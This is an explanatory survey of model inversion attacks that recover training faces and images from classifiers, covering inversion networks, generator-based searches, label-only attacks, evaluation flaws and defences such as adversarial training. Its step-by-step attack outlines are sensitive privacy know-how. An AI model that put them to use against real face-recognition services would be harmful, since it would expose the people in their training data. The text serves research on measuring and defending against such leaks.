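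How closely the recovered images resemble an average also depends on the search method. Elbaz and colleagues used an attack that works from the classifier's weights instead of its class score, and generated the candidate images with an untrained convolutional network, which favours smooth, natural-looking shapes. On a measure where lower means closer to the training images, adding the network improved the attack's result from 0.464 to 0.285 for digits with mirror symmetry, and from 0.471 to 0.314 with all eight versions. The ordinary search on the class score reached 0.482 and 0.490. The classifiers were the same in each comparison, so they had retained more information about the digits than the symmetric images showed.

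## Networks trained to run a classifier backwards

Most of the attacks described so far search for a high-scoring image. An attacker can instead train another network to reverse the classifier, taking a list of confidences and returning an image. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, did this to find out what AlexNet, a network almost identical to CaffeNet, retains about a photograph. Each reconstruction took about 5 milliseconds, compared with 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search.

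Dosovitskiy and Brox trained their networks on the same ImageNet photographs as the classifier. An attacker would not have those photographs, but Yang, Chang and Liang (2019) showed in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* that one can use public images of the same general kind instead.

### Training the inversion network

The main target was a convolutional network that recognised 530 people from the FaceScrub collection in 64-by-64-pixel greyscale images with 85.7% accuracy. For public images, Yang and colleagues used 195,727 CelebA photographs of 9,881 celebrities, after removing everyone who also appeared in FaceScrub. They called the network that reversed the classifier the inversion model.

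1. Send a public photograph to the classifier and record the confidences.
2. Keep the few largest confidences and set the rest to zero.
3. Feed the result to the inversion network, which returns an image.
4. Compute the squared difference between that image and the photograph from step 1.
5. Adjust the inversion network's weights by gradient descent to reduce the difference, then repeat with more photographs.

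The classifier stays fixed. Its confidences enter the inversion network as plain numbers, so the attacker needs no gradients from it, and black-box access is enough. The attack takes one query per public photograph. Dionysiou and colleagues put the total at 244,306 queries and about 12 hours for all classes.

Later work has reduced the access an attacker needs. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, describe an attack on services that return only a label. It estimates the confidences from the labels and trains an inversion network on the estimates. They also found that converting palmprint classifiers to 8-bit numbers, a common way to make models smaller, left a white-box attack without a usable gradient, which an inversion network would not need.

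If someone has posted their scores from an app, the attacker can feed those scores into the finished network and get an approximation of the photograph that produced them. To get a picture of a class instead, the attacker feeds in a 1 for the target person and 0 for everyone else.

### Why they cut the output down

Keeping the two largest entries of (0.6, 0.05, 0.06, 0.2, 0.09) gives (0.6, 0, 0, 0.2, 0). Yang and colleagues shortened the lists this way during training because many services and users reveal only the top few scores, and an inversion network trained on complete lists produced meaningless images from shortened ones. They also argued that dropping the small scores reduces overfitting, because the inversion network can't rely on unimportant classes.

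The small confidences do contain information, though. Dosovitskiy and Brox rebuilt photographs from AlexNet's 1,000 final scores, then tried again with only the five largest scores and with only the others. The five largest mattered little, and most of what their network could recover about the photograph came from the scores of classes that AlexNet had not predicted.

When the inversion network receives fewer of the classifier's confidences, its reconstruction loses detail about the individual photograph. In one test by Yang and colleagues, the original showed a face from the side. Given only the 10 or 50 largest confidences, the network returned a more generic, frontal face of the person. Given the 100 largest, it returned a side view.

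### The best answer is a mean

The loss in step 4 explains the generic faces. Suppose that several images x produce the same output f(x), so the inversion network has to return one image, a, for all of them. Let μ = E[x | f(x)] be the mean of those images. Then

x − a = (x − μ) + (μ − a)

E[‖x − a‖² | f(x)] = E[‖x − μ‖² | f(x)] + ‖μ − a‖²

The product of the two brackets drops out of the second line because x − μ averages to zero. The network can't change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when a = μ, so the best possible output is the mean image.

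If two equally likely faces produce the same classifier output, one pixel might be 0.9 in the first face and 0.1 in the second. Predicting 0.5 for that pixel is off by 0.4 either way, which gives a squared error of 0.16. Predicting 0.9 is right half the time and off by 0.8 the other half, which gives an average squared error of 0.32. The network therefore minimizes its squared error by returning a grey that matches neither face.

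If the classifier's output revealed more about the face, the prediction that minimizes squared error would be closer to a real face. For example, if a pixel were 0.9 in three-quarters of the faces that produce an output and 0.1 in the rest, the best prediction would be 0.7. If it were 0.9 in all of them, the best prediction would be 0.9. Searches over pixels can also produce something like an average, but because of the classifier's weights or a smoothness penalty. In a trained inversion network, the blur comes from the squared-error loss, and its extent depends on how much the output reveals about the face.

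When a classifier returns 530 precise confidences, almost no two photographs have exactly the same output, so each output could in principle identify a single image. But the inversion network is trained on a limited number of examples and produces similar images from similar outputs, so it returns roughly the mean of the images with similar outputs.

### From one photograph to a whole class

Reconstructions from AlexNet's final scores were blurry, but had the right colours and roughly the right layout. Dosovitskiy and Brox recoloured a photograph of a red apple in green and in blue, and could recover the colour from the scores. They also trained AlexNet's layers together with the inversion network to rebuild the image instead of classifying it. The pictures from the later layers were much better, so much of the blur was due to information that the classifier had discarded.

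Part of the error can also come from the inversion network. Yang and colleagues trained one on the FaceScrub classifier's own training images, and its average loss on new images was 0.1072. When they added CelebA photographs to the training, the loss fell to 0.0083. The classifier and its outputs hadn't changed, so the first network had failed to use much of the information in those outputs.

A class label gives an attacker much less information than a list of confidences. If the attacker has only the label, E[x | f(x)] is the mean of the inversion network's training images that the classifier gives that label. In the FaceScrub attack, the training images were public photographs, none of which showed the target. The reconstruction of a person is then an average of photographs of celebrities whom the classifier mistakes for that person. If the 195,727 photographs are spread evenly over the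 530 people, each average contains about 370 photographs.

Yang and colleagues gave the inversion network the label and its confidence score, using the classifier's top confidence during training and setting it to 1 for the attack. The network's output should therefore lean towards the public faces that the classifier labels most confidently. The team found the results highly recognisable and noticed that every face was frontal, although the training photographs showed many angles. They took this as a sign that the network had captured each person's features. But averaging faces turned left and right also produces a roughly frontal face, and most CelebA faces look at the camera.

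Dosovitskiy and Brox had seen something similar when they set one class score and left the other 999 at zero. The picture from the "apple" score looked more like an average of all the images in the class than the stereotypical apple they had expected. For some classes, the picture was hard to interpret.

Dionysiou and colleagues made the same point about the attack in 2023, arguing that the inversion network learns to produce an average sample for each class because many public images lead to the same class. They tested this on a classifier of the 40 people in the AT&T face dataset by averaging the public faces that it assigned to one person with a confidence of at least 0.6. The average resembled the inversion network's pictures, some of which looked very alike although they were meant to show different people.

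They also fed eight of these pictures back into the classifier. Its confidence in the intended person ranged from 0.0008 to 0.0182, below the 0.025 it would give each of 40 people if it were undecided. With a linear classifier, a true average could not score this low, because if every image in an average scores highest for one class, the average does too. This need not hold for a deep network, and the inversion network's training does not reward it for producing pictures that the classifier recognises.

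An inversion network given the full list of confidences can return more than one picture per class. *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) points out that it can return a different picture for each photograph of the same person, whereas attacks that search through a generator usually return only a few typical ones. However, the attacker must first obtain the confidences for each photograph.

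An inversion network does not always return a plain average of a class's examples. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on five of the ten handwritten digits and an inversion network on the other five. Given the classifier's full output, the inversion network fairly accurately reconstructed digits missing from its own training data, including 5, 6, 7 and 9. The results were poor when they used CIFAR-10 photographs as the public images for attacking the face and digit classifiers. The public images need not contain the target classes, but they have to be of a similar kind.

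### Close in pixels, far from realistic

The benchmark by Wen and colleagues includes this attack under the name Inv-Alignment. The table gives results for a classifier trained on 20,000 CelebA photographs, 20 per person. Fréchet inception distance (FID), the measure of realism already used to judge the smoothed searches, compares the mean and spread of features between the reconstructions and the real photographs. Better reconstructions have lower FID and squared difference and higher SSIM.

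| Attack | Squared difference from nearest photograph | SSIM | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inv-Alignment | 0.039 | 0.328 | 358 |
| DeepDream | 0.041 | 0.346 | 370 |
| PLGMI | 0.074 | 0.161 | 85 |
| Revealer | 0.088 | 0.162 | 93 |
| MI-Face | 0.126 | 0.023 | 337 |

Inv-Alignment had the lowest squared difference and the second-highest SSIM of the ten attacks in the benchmark, but the third-worst FID. The generator-based attacks PLGMI and Revealer had about twice its squared difference but a far better FID.

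Squared difference favours a blurry average, as it did with DeepDream's smoothed pictures. FID penalises these averages because they are blurrier than real photographs and vary much less as a set. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) showed that this conflict is general. The estimate with the smallest squared error usually does not look like a real image, but perfect realism never requires more than twice that error. An estimator can achieve perfect realism within that limit by picking at random among the images that fit the output, according to how likely each is.

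The two-face example shows the drawback. In this table, the distance from real faces is the smallest root-mean-square change that would turn the set of answers into the set of real pixel values.

| Answer for the pixel | Average squared error | Distance from real faces |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 or 0.3 at random | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 at random | 0.32 | 0 |

The rows follow a formula from *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026), in which the smallest possible error at a distance P from real faces is D* + (P* − P)². Here D* = 0.16 is the error of the mean and P* = 0.4 is its distance from real faces. The realistic answers look like faces, but they contain no more information than the mean about which face is correct. The generator attacks' squared differences are also roughly double Inv-Alignment's, though the comparison is loose because the benchmark measures the distance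 to the nearest training photograph, not to a particular original.

Inv-Alignment's FID ranged from 230 to 362 across the six training set sizes, with no clear trend, so a single score is unreliable. But even 230 is much worse than PLGMI's worst score of 128. Wen and colleagues also note that DeepInversion has a better FID than Inv-Alignment, at 235 against 358, although Inv-Alignment's pictures are clearly faces and some of DeepInversion's are not. Dionysiou and colleagues found a similar conflict on the AT&T faces, where their own generator-based attack had about 2.8 times the pixel error of the inversion network but a better FID, at 223 against 264.

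Inv-Alignment's coverage is also consistent with its reconstructions being averages. With 20 photographs per person, its reconstructions matched 8% of the training photographs, close to the 5% that 20 identical pictures would match. It was also the attack that failed to reproduce the black square Wen and colleagues had added to some of the training photographs. Averaging might have left a faint square, so its complete absence suggests that the inversion network also failed to use some of the information in the classifier's outputs.

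### Pictures that people recognise and classifiers do not

Zhou and colleagues cite an attack accuracy below 2% for the method, even though people can see the likeness in its pictures. Dionysiou and colleagues measured 53% with their own evaluator, on a classifier that distinguishes only 40 people, so the figure depends heavily on the set-up. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the squared-error loss, because the details that decide the class may involve only small differences in pixel values. Changing every pixel by 0.01 can change a classifier's answer, but it adds only 0.0001 to the average squared difference, so training does very little to make the inversion network reproduce such details.

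Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss when a classifier assigns the reconstruction to the wrong class. They also add adversarial examples to the public images, paired with the classifier's mistaken answers, so the inversion network must learn which small changes affect the class. They report that this greatly improves attack accuracy, even when the attacker can make no extra queries.

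## Face classifiers attacked through an image generator

Inversion networks produce blurry images because their loss rewards averages. Most attacks on face classifiers since 2020 avoid this blur by using a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. The attacker searches over those numbers instead of over pixels.

The generator usually comes from a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other on public photographs. The generator G turns a list of random numbers, the latent code z, into an image. The discriminator D learns to score real images higher than generated ones, while the generator learns to raise the scores of its own images. After enough training on faces, almost any code produces a sharp face. Averaging two codes usually produces a third face, rather than the overlay that results from averaging two photographs.

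The attacker freezes both the generator and the classifier, then looks for the code that minimises

identity loss + γ × realism loss

The identity loss is low when the classifier is confident that G(z) shows the target. The realism loss, weighted by γ, is low when G(z) looks like a real photograph. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the classifier's output back through the image to the code. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) still write the objective in this form in *Confidently Wrong*.

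### The first generator attack

*The Secret Revealer* introduced the method in 2020. Its identity loss is the negative logarithm of the confidence in the target, and its realism loss is −D(G(z)). The identity loss has 100 times the weight of the realism loss. An extra term in the generator's training encourages different codes to produce images that the classifier's inner layers represent differently. Without that term, the classifier might represent all the generated faces similarly, and the search would have no basis for choosing among them. The attacker runs the search from five random codes for 1,500 steps each and keeps the result with the lowest identity loss.

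The researchers trained three classifiers on 30,000 CelebA photographs of 1,000 people, and trained the generator on CelebA photographs of other people. They measured attack accuracy with a separate classifier that recognised the 1,000 people with 96% accuracy.

| Classifier | 2015 attack | Public photographs alone | Generator attack | Generator attack, target in evaluator's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
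| VGG16 | 0% | 0% | 28% | 53% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 44% | 72% |
| face.evoLVe | 0% | 0% | 46% | 76% |

The third column gives the results for realistic faces that the generator produced without using the classifier. None of them passed as the target, so the 28% to 46% in the next column must be due to the classifier. In another test, the attacker had a photograph of the target with the middle of the face covered. Filling the gap using only public photographs scored 34%, and the full attack scored 78% to 82%.

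The attack worked best on face.evoLVe, the strongest face recogniser of the three, whereas in 2015 the most accurate classifier gave the blurriest face. This reversal suggests that the pixel search was at least partly why the deeper networks gave poor faces in 2015.

### Why a better classifier gives away more

The same researchers proved a theorem that links a classifier's predictive power to its exposure. Suppose an attacker knows p(x), how common each face image x is in general, and has no other information about the target y. Bayes' rule combines this with the classifier's confidence p_f(y | x):

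p_f(x | y) = p_f(y | x) × p(x) / p_f(y)

Here p_f(y) is the classifier's average confidence in y over all faces. The result is the attacker's best guess at which images show the target. The classifier's predictive power for y is

U = average over y's real photographs of log p_f(y | x) − log p_f(y)

Taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule and averaging over the real photographs gives

distance between the guess and the truth = K − U

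The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. K is the distance between the target's photographs and faces in general. K does not depend on the classifier, so the classifier with the higher U always gives the better guess.

For example, suppose there are four equally common kinds of face and the target always has the first. If the classifier's confidence that a face is the target's is 0.9 for the first kind and 0.1 for each of the others, the attacker can assign a 75% probability to the right kind. That probability falls to 50% with confidences of 0.6 and 0.2, and to 27% with 0.9 and 0.8, barely above the 25% the attacker could assign without a classifier. Exposure therefore depends on how the classifier treats other people's faces as well as the target's.

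The theorem describes an ideal attacker who knows p(x) and recovers the whole distribution, whereas a real search returns a few high-scoring images. The experimental results still mostly matched the theorem. When the researchers raised predictive power by training on more photographs per person or by changing the training method, attack accuracy generally rose.

This can be true even though Yeom and colleagues found that the attacker's advantage grows with overfitting. Their measure excludes whatever the attack reveals about people in general, while the theorem is about learning what a class looks like.

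### From one image to a distribution

An attack accuracy of about 45% could mean that face classifiers retain little about each person, or that the attack was poor. In *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, Chen, Kahla and colleagues (2021) argued that the attack was poor and changed it in two ways.

The first change was to the generator's training. The discriminator had to predict the classifier's confidences for each public photograph as well as tell real images from generated ones. This pushed the generator to keep the features that the classifier uses. One test used a classifier for the digits 0 to 4 and a generator trained only on the digits 5 to 9. When the target was 0, the 2020 attack tended to produce a 6. The classifier, which had not been trained on 6s, scored it highly as a 0, but an evaluator trained on all ten digits did not. The new attack produced a 0.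 Across the digits, its accuracy was 68%, against 8% for the older attack.

The second change was to search for a region of codes instead of a single code:

z = μ + σε

Here ε is random noise, and the search adjusts the centre μ and the spread σ until codes drawn from the region score well on average. On VGG16, this change alone raised attack accuracy from 21% to 47%, the generator changes alone raised it to 43%, and both together raised it to 72%. On the other two classifiers, the full attack reached 81%, compared with 31% and 32% for the 2020 attack.

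Searching for a region of codes may work better than searching for a single code, because a region scores well only if neighbouring codes do too. Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, suggest that a search for one code can get stuck on a sharp peak, where the confidence is high but the image doesn't represent the class.

Images drawn from one person's region differ in pose, expression, hair and beard, but this variety may be a poor guide to how the person's own photographs varied. The objective doesn't reward a large σ, and the average loss over a region can't be lower than the loss at its best point, so a perfect search would shrink σ to zero. *Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2022) developed an objective that accounts for diversity as well as accuracy, and tested it on faces and chest X-rays.

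### The three stages of the Plug and Play attack

Chen and colleagues had to train a new generator for each classifier they attacked. In *Plug & Play Attacks* (2022), Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues instead used a pretrained generator, StyleGAN2, against many classifiers. Their attack on each target works as follows.

1. Draw 2,000 random codes, generate an image from each, and keep the 200 codes whose images get the highest confidence in the target, averaged with their mirror images.
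2. Adjust each code to lower the loss. At every step, crop the image at random before passing it to the classifier, so that the score has to hold for many versions of the image.
3. Crop and resize each result in 100 random ways and keep the 50 images with the highest average confidence.

The last stage removes images that lose their high scores when slightly altered. Without this stage, attack accuracy on one classifier fell from 94% to 80%. Adding a realism loss, which this attack leaves out, lowered accuracy to 79% because that loss keeps the images close to the public photographs.

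Struppek and colleagues also replaced the negative logarithm of the confidence. The slope of that loss fades as the confidence rises, so features that came from the random starting code stay in the picture. Their alternative is the Poincaré distance, which comes from hyperbolic geometry:

d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

Here u is the vector of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values, and v is a vector with 0.9999 for the target class and 0 for every other class.

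The Poincaré loss depends on the relative sizes of the logits, so it can keep falling after the confidence has levelled off. Suppose the target's logit is 12 and four others are 2, −2, 2 and −2. The confidence is already 0.9999. If the four others shrink to 1, −1, 1 and −1, the cross-entropy loss falls by only about 0.00005, but the Poincaré loss falls from 8.80 to 8.22. Replacing the Poincaré loss with cross-entropy lowered attack accuracy from 94% to 76%.

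The 94% is for an attack on a classifier of the 530 people in FaceScrub, using a generator trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs from Flickr. The same design scored 83% on CelebA and 92% on dog breeds. Struppek and colleagues also ran the earlier attacks with FFHQ photographs against a smaller FaceScrub classifier. Their own attack scored 88% there, compared with 62% for the attack by Wang and colleagues, 13% for the 2020 attack and 6% for the 2021 attack.

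### Finding the centre of a class from labels alone

All of these attacks need the classifier's weights. Kahla and colleagues showed that a generator also makes it possible to attack a service that returns only a name. They reasoned that an image far from the boundary of a class represents the class well, so their attack moves towards the middle of the region of codes whose images the service labels with the target's name.

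The attacker draws random codes until the generator turns one into an image with the target label. The attack then tests 32 random points on a sphere of radius 2 around that code and moves the code away from the average of the points with a different label. If the move would take the code out of the class, the attacker cancels it and samples again. When all 32 points have the target label, the attack increases the radius by 30%. It stops when it can't fit a larger sphere inside the class.

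For example, a code might have two numbers, currently (0, 0), and the class might cover every code whose first number is above −1. Of the four test points (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), only (−2, 0) is outside the class, so the code moves in the direction (1, 0), directly away from the boundary. With many random points, the parts parallel to the boundary cancel on average if the boundary is flat. Kahla and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers the estimated direction approaches the true gradient as the radius grows. For deep networks, their analysis predicts that the estimate gets worse again beyond some radius.

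This pattern held in their experiments on a CelebA classifier, where attack accuracy was 23% for codes that had reached a radius of 2 and 80% at a radius of about 12.6. It was 70% at 16.3, which only a fifth of the targets reached.

| Classifier's photographs | Label-only attack | 2021 attack, with weights | 2020 attack, with weights | Inversion network, with confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 76% | 82% | 32% | 1.7% |
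| PubFig83 | 66% | 62% | 24% | 2.0% |
| FaceScrub | 36% | 48% | 19% | 0.5% |

PubFig83 contains 13,600 photographs of 83 public figures. Recovering each face took between 10,000 and 16,000 queries, fewer than Fredrikson and colleagues needed to estimate a single gradient pixel by pixel. Three runs with different random starts each scored 76%, but matching scores don't show whether the runs produced similar images.

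Zhou and colleagues conclude in their survey that reconstruction quality depends on the strength of the image prior and on how much the service reveals. In this table, the prior mattered more. The label-only attack got less information from the classifier than the inversion network did, but it performed far better because it had a generator.

### What comes from the public photographs

These pictures are sharp because of the generator, which learned from photographs of other people, so their sharpness is not evidence about the classifier. Struppek and colleagues' reconstructions are 1,024 pixels on each side, far larger than the photographs that trained the classifiers, so the finest detail can't have come from the training set. The generator also adds hair, clothing and backgrounds that the classifiers' tightly cropped training photographs mostly leave out.

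If the classifier only guides the search, the recovered faces should depend on which faces the generator can produce. Several groups tested this by changing the public images used to train the generator.

| Attack | Classifier's photographs | Public images | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | CelebA | Other people in CelebA | 72% |
| Chen and colleagues | CelebA | FFHQ | 36% |
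| Chen and colleagues | CelebA | FaceScrub | 13% |
| Struppek and colleagues | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 94% |
| Struppek and colleagues | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 75% |
| Struppek and colleagues | CelebA | FFHQ | 83% |
| Struppek and colleagues | CelebA | MetFaces | 37% |
| Kahla and colleagues | CelebA | Other people in CelebA | 76% |
| Kahla and colleagues | CelebA | FFHQ | 46% |
| Kahla and colleagues | PubFig83 | Other people in PubFig83 | 66% |
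| Kahla and colleagues | PubFig83 | FFHQ | 80% |

MetFaces contains 1,336 faces from works of art. Accuracy usually falls when the public images look different from the private ones. PubFig83 is the exception, because its public part covers only 33 people. Kahla and colleagues think that a generator trained on so few faces can't produce enough variety, and that FFHQ's variety more than made up for the difference in style.

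The number of people in the public set matters less above some minimum. In *The Secret Revealer*, cutting it from 1,000 people to 100 lowered accuracy by at most seven points. Switching the public set to PubFig83 lowered accuracy by 21 to 30 points, and rotating and cropping the public faces to match the private ones recovered about half or more of that loss. These figures appear to come from the test with a partly covered face, since the scores match those from that test, so they may understate how much the public images matter when the attacker has no image of the target to start from.

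### How much of the classifier's gradient the generator uses

In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) computed the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels during an attack and found that it looked like noise. The reconstructions are still clean because the generator can't produce most of the pixel changes in that gradient.

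An attack through a generator can change the image only in ways the generator can produce. For example, suppose a generator turns a one-number code z into the two-pixel image (z, z). If the classifier's score rises by 3 per unit of brightness in the first pixel and falls by 1 per unit in the second, the pixel gradient is (3, −1). The slope with respect to z is 3 − 1 = 2, so the search brightens both pixels equally. The pixel gradient is the sum of (1, 1), which the generator can follow, and (2, −2), which it can't, so that part doesn't affect the search.

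In general, the generator projects the gradient onto the directions in which its image can change. Peng and colleagues measured how much of the gradient remains by dividing the length of the projection by the length of the whole gradient, so a score of 1 means that nothing is lost. A random gradient scores about √(k/d), where k is the number of values in the code and d is the number in the image. For a code of 100 values and a 64-by-64 colour image, that is about 0.09.

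During real attacks, the scores were only slightly higher than for random gradients. Peng and colleagues took a similar measurement on training photographs, using an image-compression network in place of the generator. Two ordinary classifiers scored about 0.15 and 0.18, which means that only 2% to 3% of the gradient's squared length lay along directions that lead to natural images.

They then retrained a classifier to align its gradients with those directions, and attacked several versions of it.

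| Version | Alignment score | Accuracy on new photographs | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.175 | 96.5% | 77.9% |
| A | 0.253 | 94.9% | 79.7% |
| B | 0.339 | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| C | 0.406 | 91.8% | 69.7% |

Versions A and B were less accurate than the ordinary classifier but slightly easier to attack, so accuracy alone does not determine how exposed a classifier is. The effect is under three points and reverses in version C, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the loss of accuracy. Changing the attack had a larger effect. Averaging the gradient over 50 randomly cropped, flipped and rotated copies of the image, which cancels some of the noise, raised the accuracy of the Plug and Play attack on one FaceScrub classifier from 82% to 94%.

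### A second classifier is a poor judge

These figures all depend on an evaluator trained on the same photographs and for the same task as the classifier under attack. Such an evaluator can classify noise from the 2015 attack, or a sharp picture of someone else, as the target person.

In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They gave Google's Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model that can compare images, each reconstruction alongside four real photographs of the target and asked whether it was the same person. When they used real photographs instead of reconstructions, Gemini answered yes for 94% of matching pairs and 4% of mismatched ones. The researchers then rescored 27 attack set-ups. The table gives some of them, including two attacks (IF-GMI and PLGMI) that also search through a generator.

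| Attack | Classifier's photographs | Public images | Evaluator | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug and Play | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91% | 28% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 96% | 34% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 73% | 2% |
| PLGMI | CelebA | Other people in CelebA | 99% | 74% |
| PLGMI | CelebA | FFHQ | 89% | 48% |
| 2021 attack | CelebA | Other people in CelebA | 73% | 70% |

No set-up reached 80% when Gemini judged the pictures. When the public images were art portraits, almost none of the pictures resembled the target, although the evaluator accepted nearly three-quarters of them.

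The evaluator was also bad at telling good reconstructions from bad ones. For the Plug and Play attack in the first row, it accepted 95% of the pictures that Gemini accepted and 90% of those that Gemini rejected. In the last row, where the evaluator and Gemini accepted nearly the same number of pictures, the figures were 75% and 70%, so the close totals are mostly not due to agreement on individual pictures.

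Ho and colleagues attribute the false positives to adversarial features, meaning patterns that raise the score without making the face look like the target. In their check, the evaluator accepted 89% of the reconstructions that Gemini had rejected and 1% of an equal number of random FFHQ photographs with randomly assigned names. This shows that the mistakes carry over from one classifier to the other, but not that invisible patterns cause them. The search might also find a face that shares a real feature with the target, such as a beard or glasses, and both classifiers might rely too heavily on that feature.

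### What people see

Gemini can be wrong too, so Ho and colleagues had four people judge each of 300 reconstructions, and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of the pictures that people accepted, but also 23% of those that people rejected. In another comparison with human judgement, Gemini had a false-positive rate of 15% and the evaluator had one of 44%. The human judgements confirmed that the evaluator accepts too many reconstructions, though excluding the 85 unclear pictures probably makes all the judges look more reliable than they are.

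Struppek and colleagues measured the distance from each reconstruction to the nearest real photograph of the target, using FaceNet, a face recognition network that they had not trained on the same task. The average distance was 0.72 for the 94% attack on FaceScrub, close to the 0.63 for real photographs, and 0.98 with art portraits. These distances, like Gemini's results, suggest that the art portraits gave poor likenesses, but they make the FFHQ reconstructions look much better than Gemini's 28% for a similar attack. A large test with human judges on the same pictures would help to settle this. In the largest recent test with human judges, reported in *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025), people recognised the right identity in 53% to 61% of reconstructions, but these came from models that answer questions about images, not from classifiers.

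Attack accuracy has another weakness besides false positives. *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* (2025) points out that an attack that repeatedly recovers one training photograph can have the same average accuracy as one that recovers many. A better evaluator could reduce the false positives but would not fix this.

The attacker has no evaluator and no real photographs, only the classifier's confidence. Zhang and colleagues tracked that confidence during Plug and Play attacks, along with the distance to the nearest real photograph of the target, which an attacker could not measure. Against an ordinary classifier, the distance shrank steadily as the confidence rose. Against classifiers trained with three published defences, the confidence neared its maximum early, while the distance hardly changed. In both cases the attacker would get a sharp face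 and a confidence near 1.

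## Face classifiers trained in ways that change what can be recovered

The owner of a face classifier can't control which generator an attacker uses, but can change how the classifier is trained. Since 2020, researchers have published many training methods meant to stop model inversion, and some cut attack accuracy on face classifiers from 88% to below 20%. Attack accuracy can fall because the classifier no longer contains the information needed to produce a recognisable picture, or because the attacker's search fails to find information that is still there. Experiments from 2026 found examples of both.

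### Features people can see and features they can't

Adversarial examples, such as the slightly altered handwritten 3s and 7s that a linear classifier mislabeled, exist partly because a classifier can use patterns that people don't notice.

Suppose a classifier has to tell two people apart, and one of them has a beard that darkens 500 pixels by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. That person's photographs also contain a faint pattern, in which each of 10,000 pixels is 0.002 brighter or darker than usual, and the other person's photographs contain the reverse. Each pixel also varies randomly by about 0.05, so nobody could see the pattern. But if the classifier adds up all 10,000 pixels, with a plus or minus sign to match the pattern, the total is about 20 for one person and −20 for the other, with random variation of about 5. The classifier can therefore identify the person almost every time from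 the faint pattern alone.

If an adversary changes every pixel by 0.004, the total for the faint pattern can move by 40, enough to make it indicate the other person. The same change moves the total over the beard's 500 pixels by only 2, while having a beard moves it by 150. In research on adversarial examples, the beard is a robust feature and the faint pattern is a non-robust one. Both predict the person in new photographs, but only the beard still does so after a tiny change to the image.

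Adversarial training makes a classifier rely on robust features. For each training photograph x with label y, the training program first searches for the small change δ that raises the loss the most, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed photograph:

minimise, over the weights, the average of [the largest loss(x + δ, y) with no pixel changed by more than ε]

In the example with ε = 0.004, the change reverses the faint pattern in every photograph. Any weight on the pattern then increases the loss, so the classifier learns to use the beard instead. Researchers measure the result as robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly after the most damaging change they can find within the limit.

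### An adversarially trained classifier for CIFAR-10

Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *Robust or Private?*, tried model inversion on CIFAR-10, where Shokri and colleagues had recovered nothing recognisable. They trained two classifiers normally and one adversarially, allowing changes of up to 10 of the 255 brightness steps. The adversarially trained classifier was 78.5% accurate on new photographs, compared with 84.9% for a normally trained one of the same design. The attack started from a plain grey image and raised the logit of the chosen class.

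The ordinary classifiers gave sharp lines, checker patterns and repeated fragments of objects, while the adversarially trained one gave clearer pictures of a single object. Turning the grey image into one classified as a bird took 1,136 steps on the adversarially trained classifier and three on the ordinary classifier of the same design.

The search on the ordinary classifier ended with a bird logit of 150, although training photographs averaged 11. When Mejia and colleagues gave this classifier the bird recovered from the adversarially trained one, the logit was 21. A recognisable bird therefore scored well, but noise-like images scored far higher, so the search produced those instead.

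The reconstructed images showed planes against blue skies, boats on water and trucks on roads, because most photographs in those classes have these backgrounds. Dogs appear in many different places, and their reconstructions had mostly plain, contrasting backgrounds. Logos on planes and advertisements on trucks came out as blurred lines.

Mejia and colleagues also varied the starting image. Starting from random noise produced varied birds from the adversarially trained classifier, but with less detail. A search that began at low resolution and added finer detail in stages produced nine birds of different colours and shapes, one of them apparently an ostrich.

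The experiment had only one fully trained adversarial classifier, and Mejia and colleagues judged the pictures mostly by eye. That classifier also trained for twice as many epochs as the ordinary ones, so adversarial training was not the only difference between them.

### What the defences were meant to do

Most defences against model inversion come from a different idea, that a classifier leaks because it stores too much information about its training images.

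| Defence | Change to training | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| MID (2020) | Penalise the information that passes from the image to a late layer | Less information about the image in the output |
| BiDO (2022) | Penalise the dependence between the image and the inner layers, and reward dependence between those layers and the label | The same |
| TL-DMI (2024) | Train the early layers on public images and freeze them | Fewer weights hold private information |
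| NegLS (2024) | Train towards a confidence slightly above 1 | Overconfidence disrupts the search |
| RoLSS (2024) | Remove a shortcut between layers near the output | The attacker's gradient gets weaker |
| Trap-MID (2024) | Teach the classifier a hidden trigger for each label | The search finds the trigger and not the face |
| MIDRE (2025) | Erase random parts of the training photographs | The classifier rarely sees a whole face |

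Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) tested the storage idea on FaceScrub classifiers in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, using the Plug and Play attack. They first computed the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), the measure BiDO is designed to lower, at four depths in a ResNet-152, a deep convolutional network. HSIC is near zero when a layer's outputs are unrelated to the images and grows as the two become more closely related.

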